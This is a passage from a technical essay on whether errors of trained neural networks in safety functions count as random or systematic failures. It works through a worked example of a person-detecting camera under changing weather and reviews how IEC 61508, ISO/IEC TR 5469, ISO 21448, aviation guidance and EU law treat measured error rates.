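| Person crouching in coloured overalls | 0 | 0.0499 | 0.0499 |
| Person in grey beside the grey cabinet | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0050 |
| **Probability of a miss, p** | | **0.0001** | **0.0050** |

The camera missed one entry in 10,000 during testing but misses one in 200 in the rain, although the network's weights have not changed. At two entries an hour, that means a miss about every seven months in dry weather and about every four days in the rain. Both rates are far above the SIL 2 limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour, so this camera would have to rely heavily on the rest of the system.

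Only 49 entries in 10,000 had to change for this to happen. If the new profile differs from the old one in a share d of all entries, p can rise by up to d. A small d therefore matters little when p is large, but it can multiply p many times when p is small. If a system errs once in a million demands, moving about one demand in 20,000 into its error region would raise its error rate roughly fiftyfold, and few operators would notice such a change in their visitors.

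Averaging over the year also hides the problem. If the rain lasts four months and people enter equally often all year, the yearly average of p is 0.0017, which is too low for the wet months and too high for the dry ones. In this case, 96 per cent of the misses fall in the wet months.

Damp can also harm the relay that cuts the power. It corrodes contacts, so a relay in a humid factory will probably fail sooner than one in a dry factory. Since the relay's failure rate also depends on its surroundings, saying that the camera's error rate is uncertain because it varies with the environment does not distinguish it from the relay's.

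Damp corrodes the relay, which stays corroded in dry weather until a technician replaces it. Rain doesn't alter the camera, but it changes what the people in front of it wear. When they stop wearing capes, p falls back to one in 10,000 without any repair, while a new camera of the same model would do no better in the rain. A yearly test in which somebody in a yellow vest walks through the zone will expose a relay that has welded shut, but will find nothing wrong with the camera in either season.

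To forecast the relay's failures, an engineer needs service records from many relays in similar conditions, whereas forecasting the camera's errors requires knowing how people will dress and move next year.

### The case for calling the errors systematic

The IEC defines a systematic failure as one that has a deterministic cause and can be eliminated only by redesign. Since the IEC recognises only random and systematic failures, and no part of the camera has degraded, the miss is systematic by elimination, even before anyone examines its cause.

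Members of the System Safety mailing list argued about the cause of machine-learning failures in December 2019, after someone circulated a taxonomy of them. Jones (2019), in *Failure Modes in ML*, saw nothing new in the subject: "Machine learned models are essentially programs", and programs do not always behave as people expect. Bruce Hunter thought it too early to dismiss such failures as ordinary software failures, though he agreed that they have a deterministic cause, which he traced to the learning process, the environment and the data. Ladkin (2019), in a reply under the same title, questioned whether the cause is deterministic. Training takes trillions of calculations with rounded numbers, and he doubted that anyone could determine the effect of the rounding.

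Ladkin's doubt is about how the weights were produced, but the definition is about how the failure occurs. Suppose a telephone call distracted a programmer, who typed 12 bar instead of 10 as the shutdown threshold. The resulting failure counts as systematic whether or not the distraction was deterministic, because the controller fails at 11 bar every time. The same holds for the camera once its weights are frozen. The rounding is also less mysterious than it seemed in 2019, because engineers can now make training runs on GPUs match bit for bit.

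The doubt applies more strongly to the words "a certain cause". In the threshold case, a reviewer can point to the number 12, but the cause of the missed technician is the combined effect of millions of weights and all the pictures that shaped them. Saying that these together caused the miss is true but hardly informative.

Hunter added that a network that goes on learning after its developers have approved it may pick up further systematic faults in service. In that case w changes as well as Q, and both changes undermine a past estimate of p. Ladkin recalled that about ten years earlier NASA had seemed to see some hope of analysing static networks mathematically, but none for networks that keep learning. The camera's developers avoided this difficulty by freezing the network.

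The second half of the definition fits less well. Retraining counts as a design change, but it may only move the error to other images. Littlewood and colleagues treat a fault as the part of the error region that becomes correct when the fault is fixed, and the gain from the fix is the probability of that part under Q. Suppose retraining teaches the camera to detect people in grey but makes it miss people carrying ladders, who make up 3 entries in 10,000 in every season. In the wet season p falls from 0.0050 to 0.0003, but in the dry season it rises from 0.0001 to 0.0003. The IEC's wording assumes that a modification eliminates the cause, but here whether the modification helps depends on the season.

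Even so, an earlier paper from the car industry's side of the debate found no need for a new category. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) grants that some faults are peculiar to machine learning, such as a fault in the training set or in the learning algorithm. But it argues that such a fault can only raise the component's error rate, and that an error is an incorrect output for some input, which is also how most programs fail. It concludes that the existing recommendations on failure analysis apply. The premise seems right, but it fits poorly with the conclusion. If a fault can only raise the error rate, the error rate is the natural measure of the fault, and the standards' treatment of software does not include one.

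Some who call the errors systematic reject measurement altogether. According to *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), measuring the safety of software through random failures is technically infeasible and does not help to uncover the design problems behind its systematic failures. The paper is right that measurement does not uncover design problems, since a tester can find a failure probability of 0.0001 without learning that the trouble is grey cloth against grey paint. But calling measurement infeasible goes too far, because a program's failures under realistic inputs can be counted even though software does not physically degrade. Counting becomes impractical when failures are extremely rare, but this applies equally to hardware such as relays.

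The paper's example of a systematic failure is a race condition, a bug in which two parts of a program wrongly access the same variable at once. This is an odd choice because, although the cause is fixed in the design, whether the bug occurs on a given run depends on timing that the tester may not control. Anyone who wanted to know how much the bug matters would have to count how often it occurs.

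Daniels and Tudor, two practitioners of software assurance, make a better objection to measurement in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (2022). Statistical models often treat runs of a program as a Bernoulli process, like repeated coin tosses, which requires the probability of failure to be the same on every run. That probability can change because of the program's memory or its environment. A program that counts its runs in a 16-bit counter may work 65,535 times and then be certain to fail on the next run, when the counter wraps round to zero. A program that mishandles 29 February, started on 1 March 2016, would have run for 35,040 hours without failure by the end of 28 February 2020 and failed the next day.

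Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replied that these examples never satisfied the conditions for a Bernoulli process, so they cannot show that the model is flawed. He is right about the logic. The leap-year program's trial included no leap day, and a statistician who knew that would not have predicted its behaviour on one. But Daniels and Tudor are right that people often fail to notice in time that the conditions are not met. The objection about memory hardly affects the camera, because its network processes each image separately. The objection about the environment applies in full, because an observer who logged 1,000 entries in the dry summer would have had a 90 per cent chance of seeing no misses, while 1,000 entries logged in the rain would include about five.

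### The case for calling the errors random

Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, reach the opposite classification. Braband works for the railway supplier Siemens Mobility and Schäbe for the testing company TÜV Rheinland. They argue that functional safety requires a predictable system. Ordinary software is predictable when developers have reduced systematic failures to a negligible level. A learned system cannot meet that condition because it will always make some errors, but it can be statistically predictable. They therefore count its errors as random dangerous failures, which use up part of the standard's allowance for such failures.

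They locate the source of these failures in "a random behavior of the software itself", and their own worked example shows why that phrase is doubtful. A system sorts objects into "left" and "right" using one measured value. The values of the left objects follow a normal distribution, and the system calls an object "right" if its value exceeds a cut-off z. The probability of mistaking a left object for a right one is

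α = 1 − Φ((z − m) / σ)

where m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the left objects, and Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most u. To put numbers in, take m = 0, σ = 1 and z = 2. Then α is 2.3 per cent. An object with the value 2.3 is on the wrong side of the cut-off and gets the wrong label however many times it comes back. The randomness lies entirely in which objects arrive, as in the formula for p. If the left objects drift so that their mean becomes 1, α rises to 16 per cent, about seven times as much, and the rule "right if above 2" is still the same rule.

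The example contains a second uncertainty, because m and σ are unknown and the system has to estimate them from a training sample. Braband and Schäbe therefore replace the estimates with pessimistic confidence limits. This is good practice, but this uncertainty is about fixed quantities, and a larger sample would reduce it. No amount of data on relays, by contrast, will show when a particular relay will weld shut.

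They recognise how much the environment matters. They require all copies of the system to operate in environments at least similar to the one in which it learned, and they suggest that developers may have to add rules limiting where it can be used. Under those conditions, their practical advice to measure the errors and count them against the target holds up well, but the label of random hardware failure does not. An engineer who uses that label may treat the camera's p as a property of the device and multiply it by the number of cameras without considering how rain affects it.

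Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) make the other well-known argument for randomness, a statistical one, in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*. They wrote it for DEEL, a French and Canadian research programme on dependable and explainable learning, with members from Airbus, Renault, Thales and the French railways. They begin with measurement, where random errors make repeated measurements of the same quantity differ, and systematic errors, which statisticians call bias, shift every measurement in the same way. They then give the ISO 26262 definitions of random hardware failure and systematic failure, but replace ISO's word "failure" with "error". In machine learning, they argue, all modelling is "stochastic by nature" and therefore subject to random errors, and the two types of error appear as bias and variance. They conclude from this that current software standards do not apply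 to learned software and that the industry needs new ones.

Bias and variance are two parts of the error in models of the same kind trained on different samples of data. Bias comes from wrong assumptions in the learning algorithm and remains when the models are averaged. Variance comes from the models' sensitivity to small changes in the training data.

Suppose the developers train ten networks on ten different samples, and four of the networks miss the technician in a given picture. If 1 stands for "person" and 0 for "no person", the right answer is 1 and the average answer is 0.6. The squared bias is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, and the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. They add up to 0.40, the share of networks that miss. Variance, or "random error" in the white paper's terms, therefore makes up more than half of the expected error.

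But the factory buys one camera with one network. If that network is one of the four, it misses the technician in that picture every time, and if it is one of the six, it always detects him. The variance describes randomness in the training process, which ended before the camera was delivered. Delseny and colleagues restrict their paper to models that finish learning before they enter service, so this applies to every system they consider.

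A few pages later, the same paper defines the *risk* of a model as its average loss over input and label pairs drawn at random from their joint distribution. If a miss has a loss of 1 and everything else a loss of 0, and each draw is an entry into the danger zone, the risk is p. This correctly places the randomness in the inputs, and the earlier passage would have been stronger if it had started with this definition.

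Theorists of software reliability had separated these two random choices decades earlier. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* describes a precise duality between the choice of input and the choice of program. One can ask how likely a given program is to fail on a randomly chosen input, or how likely a randomly chosen program is to fail on a given input. Researchers need the second question to understand why separately developed programs fail together, but only the first matters for the safety of one camera that is already installed.

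Delseny and colleagues may still be right that software standards need changing. Their better reason, given early in the white paper, is that a learned component's behaviour comes from data, whereas a classical program's comes from instructions. That argument does not depend on calling the errors random.

### AI as a third technology

Putzer and Wozniak's *Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems*, a 2020 white paper from the Bavarian research institute fortiss, proposes that AI is "a third kind of technology aside hardware and software" because it is developed differently. A programmer writes each unit of software to meet stated requirements, and a reviewer can trace the code back to those requirements. A neural network's requirements are implicit in the data its developers collected, and nobody can trace a requirement to a particular weight. Designing and training a network also takes different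 skills from designing and writing a program.

Putzer and Wozniak therefore give AI its own branch in the development process, alongside hardware and software. Each kind of AI has an *AI blueprint*, a template for the development steps. The blueprint for a neural network that learns from labelled examples resembles the V-shaped process that engineers already use for software, with data preparation, network design and training, and a verification step for each. The developers receive the component's requirements and a required performance level, and return the finished component with an *uncertainty confidence indicator* (UCI), a value that indicates the trustworthiness achieved through the methods and metrics.

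The UCI could be the number that software has always lacked, but the white paper does not define how to calculate it and leaves the fuller discussion to later publications. Braband and Schäbe had similarly complained that Putzer's earlier proposal for λ_AI, a measure like a hazard rate, lacked a concise definition. Without a definition of the UCI, an engineer does not know whether it is a probability, and so cannot add it to the PFH of the relay or tell whether it should change when the rain starts. A value that the developers fix at delivery would not change with the season.

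The white paper inspired VDE-AR-E 2842-61, an application rule from the German electrical engineering association VDE. According to Adler (2022), a safety researcher at the Fraunhofer institute for software engineering, the rule defines the terms "AI element" and "AI technology". The abstract of the rule's first part, on the standards portal StandICT.eu, describes a lifecycle modelled on IEC 61508. According to VDE's *Development and trustworthiness of autonomous/cognitive systems* (2025), the current version of the fifth part, on development at the technology level, has been valid since July 2025.

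The term "uncertainty-related failures" does not appear in Putzer and Wozniak's paper or in VDE's catalogue description of the fifth part. These published descriptions support the claim that AI, as a third technology, needs its own development process, but not the stronger claim that it has a third class of failure. Anyone who cites the rule to justify a separate class should identify the clause that defines it.

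Even if machine learning is a third technology alongside hardware and software, it doesn't follow that its errors are a third kind of failure, neither random nor systematic. A single technology can fail in both ways. A relay can wear out, which is a random failure, or its designer can choose the wrong relay, which is a systematic one. ISO/PAS 8800 comes closer to naming another way of failing with its concept of output insufficiencies.

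### Systematic in cause and open to measurement

In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022), Kläs, Jöckel, Adler and colleagues at the Fraunhofer institute accept most of the case for calling the errors systematic. A learned component in the same state gives the same output for the same input, as other software does, and they agree that this is why safety standards set no probabilistic targets for software.

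They disagree with that tradition about the consequences, because a systematic fault that becomes active in service still counts against the numerical target. Concentrating on avoiding and removing faults is reasonable for ordinary software, but they argue that for learned components one should also forecast the probability that a remaining fault will become active. Such components almost certainly contain faults that testing has not removed, and good techniques exist for estimating how often those faults matter.

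This position describes the camera better than the others. It keeps the IEC's account of the cause, so the developers still have to look for the grey-on-grey weakness and reduce it. It also keeps the measurement that Braband and Schäbe wanted, without attributing the randomness to the software. Kläs and colleagues keep the duty to reduce faults as a separate line of argument, in which the developers must show that they have removed faults as far as reasonably practicable, even where the measured rate already meets the target.

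The weakness is the one that Daniels and Tudor identified, and Kläs and colleagues deal with part of it. They ask the developers to state a *target application scope*, the conditions for which they built the component. Let o be the probability that a use falls outside the scope, and p_in the probability of a dangerous error inside it. Since nobody can test everything outside, they assume the worst, namely that every outside use ends in an error:

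p ≤ p_in (1 − o) + o

In their example, a car has to recognise stop signs on public streets in Germany and may miss no more than 2 in 1,000 without a warning. If 5 uses in 10,000 fall outside this scope, for instance because the car has crossed into France, the developers must show by testing that p_in, the failure probability within the scope, is at most about 0.0015.

The result for the wet season depends on how the developers word the scope. If they limit it to dry weather, the rainy third of the year falls outside it, and the bound on p is a little over 0.33. The true average was 0.0017, so the bound is safe but nearly 200 times too high, and no one could get the camera approved with it. If they define the scope as "indoor factory floors", it includes the rainy months and o is zero. The formula then relies on p_in alone, which is wrong by a factor of 50 in the wet months if it was measured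 in summer. The method assumes that the test images are a representative sample of the scope, which is false here, but the developers could not tell that from the scope itself.

The remedy is to test in the rain, or to collect wet-weather images and weight them by how often it is wet. With a third of the year wet, the estimate is two thirds of 0.0001 plus one third of 0.0050, which gives the true 0.0017. Reweighting helps only with conditions that the developers have anticipated and sampled. Littlewood and colleagues warned in 2001 that a program's reliability is specific to a particular environment, and that techniques for predicting it in a different one did not exist.

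### Bias and variance in language models

Language-model researchers have recently returned to bias and variance, in a form that looks even closer to the safety terms. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI models fail consistently, by pursuing a wrong goal (bias), or erratically, by taking actions that serve no goal (variance). They compare failures dominated by variance to industrial accidents.

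They define variance differently from the DEEL white paper. They take one fixed model, without retraining it, and ask it the same question at least 30 times with different random seeds. On the multiple-choice tests, they also vary the worked examples that precede the question. Bias is the error in the model's typical answer, and variance is the scatter around that answer. They call variance's share of the total error *error-incoherence*.

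For a yes-or-no question the measure has a simple form. Suppose a language model that examines camera images answers "no person" with probability q when somebody is there. With squared error, the squared bias is q², the variance is q(1 − q), and their sum is q. The incoherence is therefore 1 − q. At q = 0.03 nearly all of the error is variance, at q = 0.6 only 40 per cent is, and at q = 1, where the model misses the person every time, there is none. (Hägele and colleagues mainly use a different error measure, but they report similar results with this one.)

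Researchers tested models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance, which they call incoherence. This held even among answers to the same question. When they split the answers to each science question at the median length of reasoning, the longer half was markedly more incoherent, though about equally accurate. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their incoherence stayed level or rose, a trend the researchers describe as noisy.

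It is tempting to read bias as systematic failure and variance as random failure, but the camera shows that this does not work. Its network is frozen and gives one answer per image, so every miss is pure bias and the incoherence is zero, in the dry season and in the wet. Yet the misses arrive at unpredictable times and at a rate that somebody could measure. Variance is no better a match for random hardware failure, since it comes mostly from sampling, which is a design choice. Under the IEC's definitions, both the bias and the variance are systematic. (A processor with an intermittent fault would add to the scatter as well, and this measure would not separate its contribution from that of the sampling.)

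The comparison with industrial accidents also needs care, because many of those accidents have entirely consistent causes, such as a shutdown threshold set to 12 bar instead of 10.

The split is more useful for choosing a remedy. If the language model misses a person with probability 0.03 on each draw, a majority vote over three independent draws cuts the miss rate to 0.26 per cent. If the probability is 0.6, the same vote raises the miss rate to 65 per cent, and the developers have to change the model or the scene. Hägele and colleagues also found that combining several answers reduces incoherence.

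*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) splits errors in another way, which is closer to what an assessor wants to know. The study calculates the squared error between the scores that language models give to transcripts and an intended target. A statistical model then estimates how much of the variation in error is associated with the transcript, the scoring item, the language model, the prompt and their combinations. The developer can choose the language model and the prompt, but not the transcript or the item.

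For the camera, an engineer could divide up the errors in this way by running several candidate networks, each with several detection thresholds, on the same recorded entries. If most of the variation came from the choice of network and threshold, a different design would remove many of the misses, as the second half of the IEC's definition of systematic failure requires. If most of it came from the entries, with every network tending to miss the same people in grey, similar design changes would achieve little, and repainting the cabinet would help more.

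## What the standards allow to be quantified

The camera's misses have a fixed cause and occur at a rate that testers can measure. The rules that cover the machine determine whether an assessor may ask for that rate and what it counts towards. Several of the most relevant documents were still drafts in early December 2026.

### The 2010 edition of IEC 61508

The current edition of IEC 61508 is the second, from 2010. An assessor who applies it to the camera can ask for the PFH of the hardware from lens to brake, including the processor and memory that run the network, and for the safe failure fraction of each device. For the ordinary code, the assessor can ask for evidence of a systematic capability of 2. The edition also allows some statistical evidence for software. It recommends probabilistic testing from SIL 2 upwards, and an informative annex to part 7 explains how to infer a failure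 probability for existing software from its record in use. Neither passage was written with trained networks in mind, and the edition has no rule for assessing the measured share of people a network misses.

Table A.2 of part 3 rates a specific use of AI, "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". It gives this use no recommendation either way at SIL 1 and rates it as not recommended above that. The usual summary, as in the chip maker Analog Devices' blog post *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applies these ratings to AI in general, and some readers think the edition advises against trained networks altogether.

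Table A.2 lists techniques for designing software architecture. The entries just before the one on AI include returning to an earlier sound state after a fault, retrying a failed operation, and dropping less important functions to preserve the essential ones. The entry after it is dynamic reconfiguration, which shifts work from a failed part of the system to a healthy one. All of these help a running system cope with faults, and so does the AI described in part 7, which forecasts and corrects faults using rules derived from the specification. The AI entry would cover a program that detected a stuck bit in the camera's memory and found its own way around it. It does not apply to the network that looks for people, because that network corrects no faults.

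This reading removes an obstacle, but the network still has to meet the rest of part 3, whose techniques assume that engineers break requirements down into code. The IET says developers must close the resulting gap between AI methods and conventional good practice with alternative safety arguments. An assessor could therefore reject the camera for reasons other than table A.2.

In EN 50716, the European railway software standard, the corresponding table has an entry that does concern trained functions, "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning". iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* reproduces part of a draft amendment from April 2026, in which the drafters explain that the table is for the architecture of functions that run in service and does not apply directly to development tools. If a machine-learning function needs a SIL, developers would have to write the software for the model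 and the training algorithm according to the standard's ordinary requirements. The drafters also warn that training data are unlikely to represent every possible input, which makes it hard to show how much a test has covered. They offer no numerical method for solving this problem, and describe the amendment as guidance without new technical requirements.

### The third edition

The IEC sent a draft of the new part 3 to a vote in February 2025 and registered the final text for approval in June 2026. Voting on parts 1 and 3 closed on 13 November 2026. The IEC's records now show the proof as returned but still list both parts as in development. The *Standards Development* web page of the 61508 Association, an industry group, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date, although its dates for earlier stages are outdated. An assessor signing a report in December 2026 therefore has to work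 from the 2010 text.

The scope of the new part 1 addresses AI. The IEC's 2025 draft sorts software into three technology classes. Engineers can develop and review class I software under existing functional safety standards. Class II software needs extra methods, and for class III nobody has identified methods that are good enough. The draft's scope item on AI applies the standard to class I, and to class II together with the additional requirements of a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, but does not mention class III. The IEC's summary of the final version lists the clarification on AI among the main changes but does not give the wording, so the published clause may differ in detail.

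Under a note to the same item, the SIL concept "can be applied to the hardware used to execute or implement software algorithms" of class I, II or III. An engineer may therefore calculate a PFH for the camera's processor and count its bit flips against the SIL 2 limit, even if the network belongs to class III. The note does not confine SILs to hardware, though it is easy to misread that way. Such a limit would conflict with the item above it, which applies the whole standard to class I software. For a class III network, the processor's PFH would be valid but could mislead, because it does not measure how often the network misses people.

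Another note in the draft scope allows developers to apply the standard to part of a safety function, but this does not produce a final SIL for that part. A supplier could therefore offer evidence that a network is suitable for a SIL 2 function, but could not correctly call it a "SIL 2 network".

The IEC's list of changes to part 3 includes a new annex with guidance on "data driven systems", a term that could confuse readers who work with machine learning. In the 2010 edition, the term refers to software that engineers configure by entering data, such as a table of shutdown thresholds. The new annex probably covers the same kind of software, not models trained on data.

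### Technology classes and usage levels

The three classes come from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in January 2024. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical national edition. Technical reports contain guidance and no requirements, but Ladkin points out in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024) that courts and other outside bodies treat them as evidence of how the profession thinks things should be done.

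TR 5469 classifies each element of a system separately, so a single product can contain several classes. A C++ library that multiplies matrices for a camera's neural network can be class I, because engineers can review it like any other code. A deep learning model is more likely to be class II or class III. A trained model can also be class I if it has so few parameters that an engineer can understand and verify them after training. For example, a rule that stops a machine when the weight on a floor mat exceeds a threshold could qualify, even if a program chose the threshold from recorded data.

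The boundary between class II and class III is less clear. Class II requires that developers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. TR 5469 does not set a numerical threshold for this, so two assessors could reasonably put the camera's network in different classes. This was a minor problem while the classes appeared only in a technical report, but under the third edition the class will determine whether the standard covers the network.

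The second axis of the scheme is the usage level, which describes the AI's role. The camera examples here are illustrations.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, where it can make automatic decisions | The network stops the machine |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automatic decisions | A second network tells a technician that the lens is dirty |
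| B1, B2 | Used only in development; B1 if the resulting function can decide automatically, B2 if it cannot | An AI tool drafts the code that operates the relay (B1) |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A network warns people away from the danger zone, so that fewer enter |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | A network counts finished parts on a separate computer |

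For class I, developers can apply the existing standards at every level. For class II, they need appropriate additional requirements at levels A1 to C. When the committee published the report, it knew of no adequate additional requirements for class III at those levels. At level D, the existing standards are enough for any class because the AI cannot affect the safety function. For levels A1 to C, the committee assumed that learning finishes before the system enters service.

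The camera is a level A1 application, and its network is class II at best.

### Failure rates in TR 5469

TR 5469 allows more quantification than IEC 61508, and one of its examples resembles the camera case. To validate a safety stop on site, engineers repeat it several times and check statistically that it stays within limits. To validate a function that detects people, they test it on a large database of cases. They derive the database's size and coverage from the target failure rate and the confidence interval. Where no proof of correctness is possible, the committee expects developers to derive acceptable failure rates from the overall system goals and to justify those rates.

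According to the report, such a test gives a confidence interval for the largest plausible error on a given distribution of inputs, not a hard upper limit on the network's error rate. The committee's key assumption is that the test data resemble the data in service. The probability p of a miss under an input profile is the same kind of estimate, and its weakness in the wet season comes from the same assumption.

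The National Academies' research report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) takes a similar position. It states that formal methods for proving properties of a network do not scale to large networks, so verification has to rely on testing, including tests that estimate error rates.

TR 5469 suggests including more rare events with serious consequences in the test data, in proportion to their risk rather than their frequency, but this can distort the measured failure rate. In dry weather, the camera misses only people in grey beside the cabinet, who make up one entry in 10,000. A test of 10,000 ordinary entries would contain about one such case and might easily contain none. Raising the share to one in 100 gives about 100 cases, enough to find the weakness. But the raw miss rate is then 1 per cent, a hundred times the true rate of 0.01 per cent. To recover the true rate,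 the testers must count each grey case as a hundredth of a case. An assessor should therefore ask how a test set was composed before comparing its result with any target.

The report is also inconsistent about class III. Its table gives no adequate methods for this class, but its passage on statistical evaluation allows developers to use the results to justify both class II and class III technologies. The committee probably meant that statistics are helpful but insufficient for class III, which would reconcile the two.

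### Ladkin's objection

Ladkin criticizes how TR 5469 describes an AI system. In the wording he quotes, an AI's capability comes from a model, which represents knowledge, and an algorithm, which uses the model and the inputs to reach a result such as a prediction. He compares the model to an oracle that the algorithm consults. On this account, the algorithm is like a software library and contains little knowledge about the application, so conventional safety methods can often handle it.

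His counterexample is adaptive control. In trials from the 1990s onwards, NASA used neural networks to help pilots fly aircraft whose normal control surfaces were unavailable. One was an MD-11 airliner that the crew steered by engine thrust alone. The network was trained beforehand but kept adapting in flight. In such a system, sensors feed data into a model of the aircraft and its surroundings, a controller reads the model and sends commands to the actuators, and the sensors pick up the aircraft's response.

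The neural network is in the controller, where TR 5469's picture has only the conventional algorithm. It receives information fixed in advance and does not query the model. It outputs a command rather than a prediction, and a wrong command can bring the aircraft down. Ladkin concludes that TR 5469 does not adequately address the safety of such controllers.

He is right about the text he quotes, but the published report is worded differently, so he may have been working from a draft. In the published version, the two parts are a model and its parameters, and the comparison with software libraries applies to the model without its parameters. A neural controller fits this description because the network's structure is the model and its weights are the parameters. Learning in flight is the harder problem, and the table of usage levels excludes it from every level between A1 and C.

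Neither version of the objection affects the frozen camera, but when a controller keeps adapting, past measurements of its failure rate also become invalid.

### How far TS 22440 has got

ISO/IEC TS 22440, the specification that class II software will need under the third edition, is not yet final. It has three parts. Part 1 contains requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project record, part 1 is for use with the applicable functional safety standards. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes part 2 as guidance, and part 3 will give examples of application.

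According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, part 1 entered the work programme in May 2024. Voting and comments on a committee draft of part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC record. A committee draft is an early formal stage, and a technical specification normally goes through at least one more ballot before publication.

If the IEC publishes its third edition first, the standard will for a time cover class II software only in combination with requirements that are not yet published. An assessor could use the drafts or TR 5469 in the meantime, but would have to defend that choice without a published rule.

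### Acceptance criteria and validation targets for cars

Under ISO 21448, car makers can make a numerical safety argument without using SILs or classifying an error as random. Developers set an *acceptance criterion* for when the remaining risk is no longer unreasonable. They then set a *validation target*, the value that testing must reach to support the claim that the criterion is met.

Suppose a machine relies on a camera to detect people, and its developers decide that it may injure somebody no more than once in 10 million hours. If one missed person in ten is injured, because the others are out of reach or get clear in time, the camera may miss somebody no more than once in a million hours. Validation would then need about 3 million hours without a miss, so that a camera that only just exceeded the limit would have no more than a 5 per cent chance of passing. One camera would take about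 340 years to run that long, so the developers would have to pool hours from many cameras or replay recordings of people entering the area.

The limit of one miss in a million hours happens to equal the SIL 2 limit, but it covers misses that occur while every part is working as designed, which the PFH calculation leaves out. This makes the ISO 21448 route better suited to a learned component. However, developers choose the acceptance criterion themselves under ISO 21448, which gives them more freedom to pick a number they can meet. They have to justify their choice, for instance by comparison with human drivers or an existing system.

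ISO/PAS 8800 extends the approach to AI systems. Its scope includes deriving safety requirements for the AI function and collecting evidence for an assurance argument about the whole vehicle. A measured error rate is evidence for one claim in that argument, alongside evidence about the training data, the architecture and the vehicle's other safeguards. The document does not set an acceptable error rate, which still has to come from the vehicle's acceptance criteria.

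Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025), in *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*, describe the safety case as the core concept of ISO/PAS 8800. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context, with evidence for each claim. They contrast ISO/PAS 8800 with the documents that apply to machinery (ISO 13849, IEC 61508, TR 5469 and TS 22440), which do not provide for safety cases. A car engineer can therefore present a measured miss rate in the safety case, while a machine builder first has to persuade the assessor that it is relevant.

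They also caution that even a safety case that follows the available guidance may not convince the independent bodies that approve machinery. Researchers have proposed several structures for safety cases but have not agreed on when to use each.

### Failure rates in aviation

In aviation, the dispute over classification has reached the drafting committees. Pai (2023), in *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, a message to the System Safety mailing list, reported a disagreement over whether a machine-learning model has a failure rate. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepted that such models have failure modes and failure rates in a proposed second issue of its concept paper on machine learning. Pai thought this contradicted EASA's position that software has neither.

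The complaint has some force, since the argument for assigning a failure rate to a frozen network applies equally to an ordinary program. EASA could reply that the difference is practical, because a network's remaining error rate is often large enough to measure. That would justify asking for a failure rate only for networks, but not claiming that ordinary software has none. EASA published the final second issue in March 2024.

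A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two organisations that write aviation standards, is preparing more detailed guidance as ARP6983/ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), an August slide presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration, sets out the draft's approach. Once deployed, a machine-learning model counts as software and is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. The committee treats supporting hardware, such as sensors and graphics processors, as random hardware. Yet the same slide equates safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and the acceptance of errors.

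These statements are compatible if the accepted error rate is part of the requirement, so that a model can make some errors and still count as correct. Suppose the camera must detect at least 998 of every 1,000 people in a specified test. A network that misses two meets the requirement, and one that misses five does not. Engineers then use the error rate as a pass mark and do not add it to the hardware failure rates. This works only if the engineers who set the requirement have already allowed for the two misses in their safety assessment of the whole system, and the slides do place requirement-setting at that level.

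The first issue is also limited to supervised learning, in which the model trains on labelled examples, and to models that stop learning before they enter service. On aircraft, developers cannot use it for functions that the hazard analysis places above design assurance level C. The levels run from A, for functions whose failure could destroy the aircraft, to E, for those whose failure has no effect on safety. Level C is for functions whose failure would be serious but not catastrophic, for example by greatly increasing the crew's workload.

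The schedule has slipped. The first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The camera would fall under the EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. It sets safety objectives but no failure rates. If manufacturers follow harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, their product is presumed to conform to the regulation.

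The regulation requires safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" to be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation that EU countries authorise for this purpose. Wolny and colleagues read the phrase as covering only systems that continue to develop after they enter service. On that reading, the rule does not cover the frozen camera, but it would if the developers let the camera retrain every night on pictures from the factory.

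A manufacturer that freezes the network may still need an outside assessment. The regulation has a separate group for protective devices that detect people, and a notified body may be needed for these if no harmonised standard exists for the product. This also affects the camera's status under the EU's AI Act, which classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component and the product law requires a third-party assessment. Two identical cameras could therefore face different obligations depending on whether the harmonised standard was finished. The law would not set a miss rate in either case.

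Wolny and colleagues also object that neither the regulation nor the AI Act explains why meeting its requirements should make a product safe. The camera's manufacturer could document its data, manage its risks and provide for human oversight, and the law would still not settle whether one miss in 10,000 entries is acceptable. The acceptable miss rate has to come from a standard or from the manufacturer's own argument.

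| Document | What it quantifies | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, second edition | Hardware failures, as PFDavg or PFH; software gets a grade | Current edition, published in 2010 |
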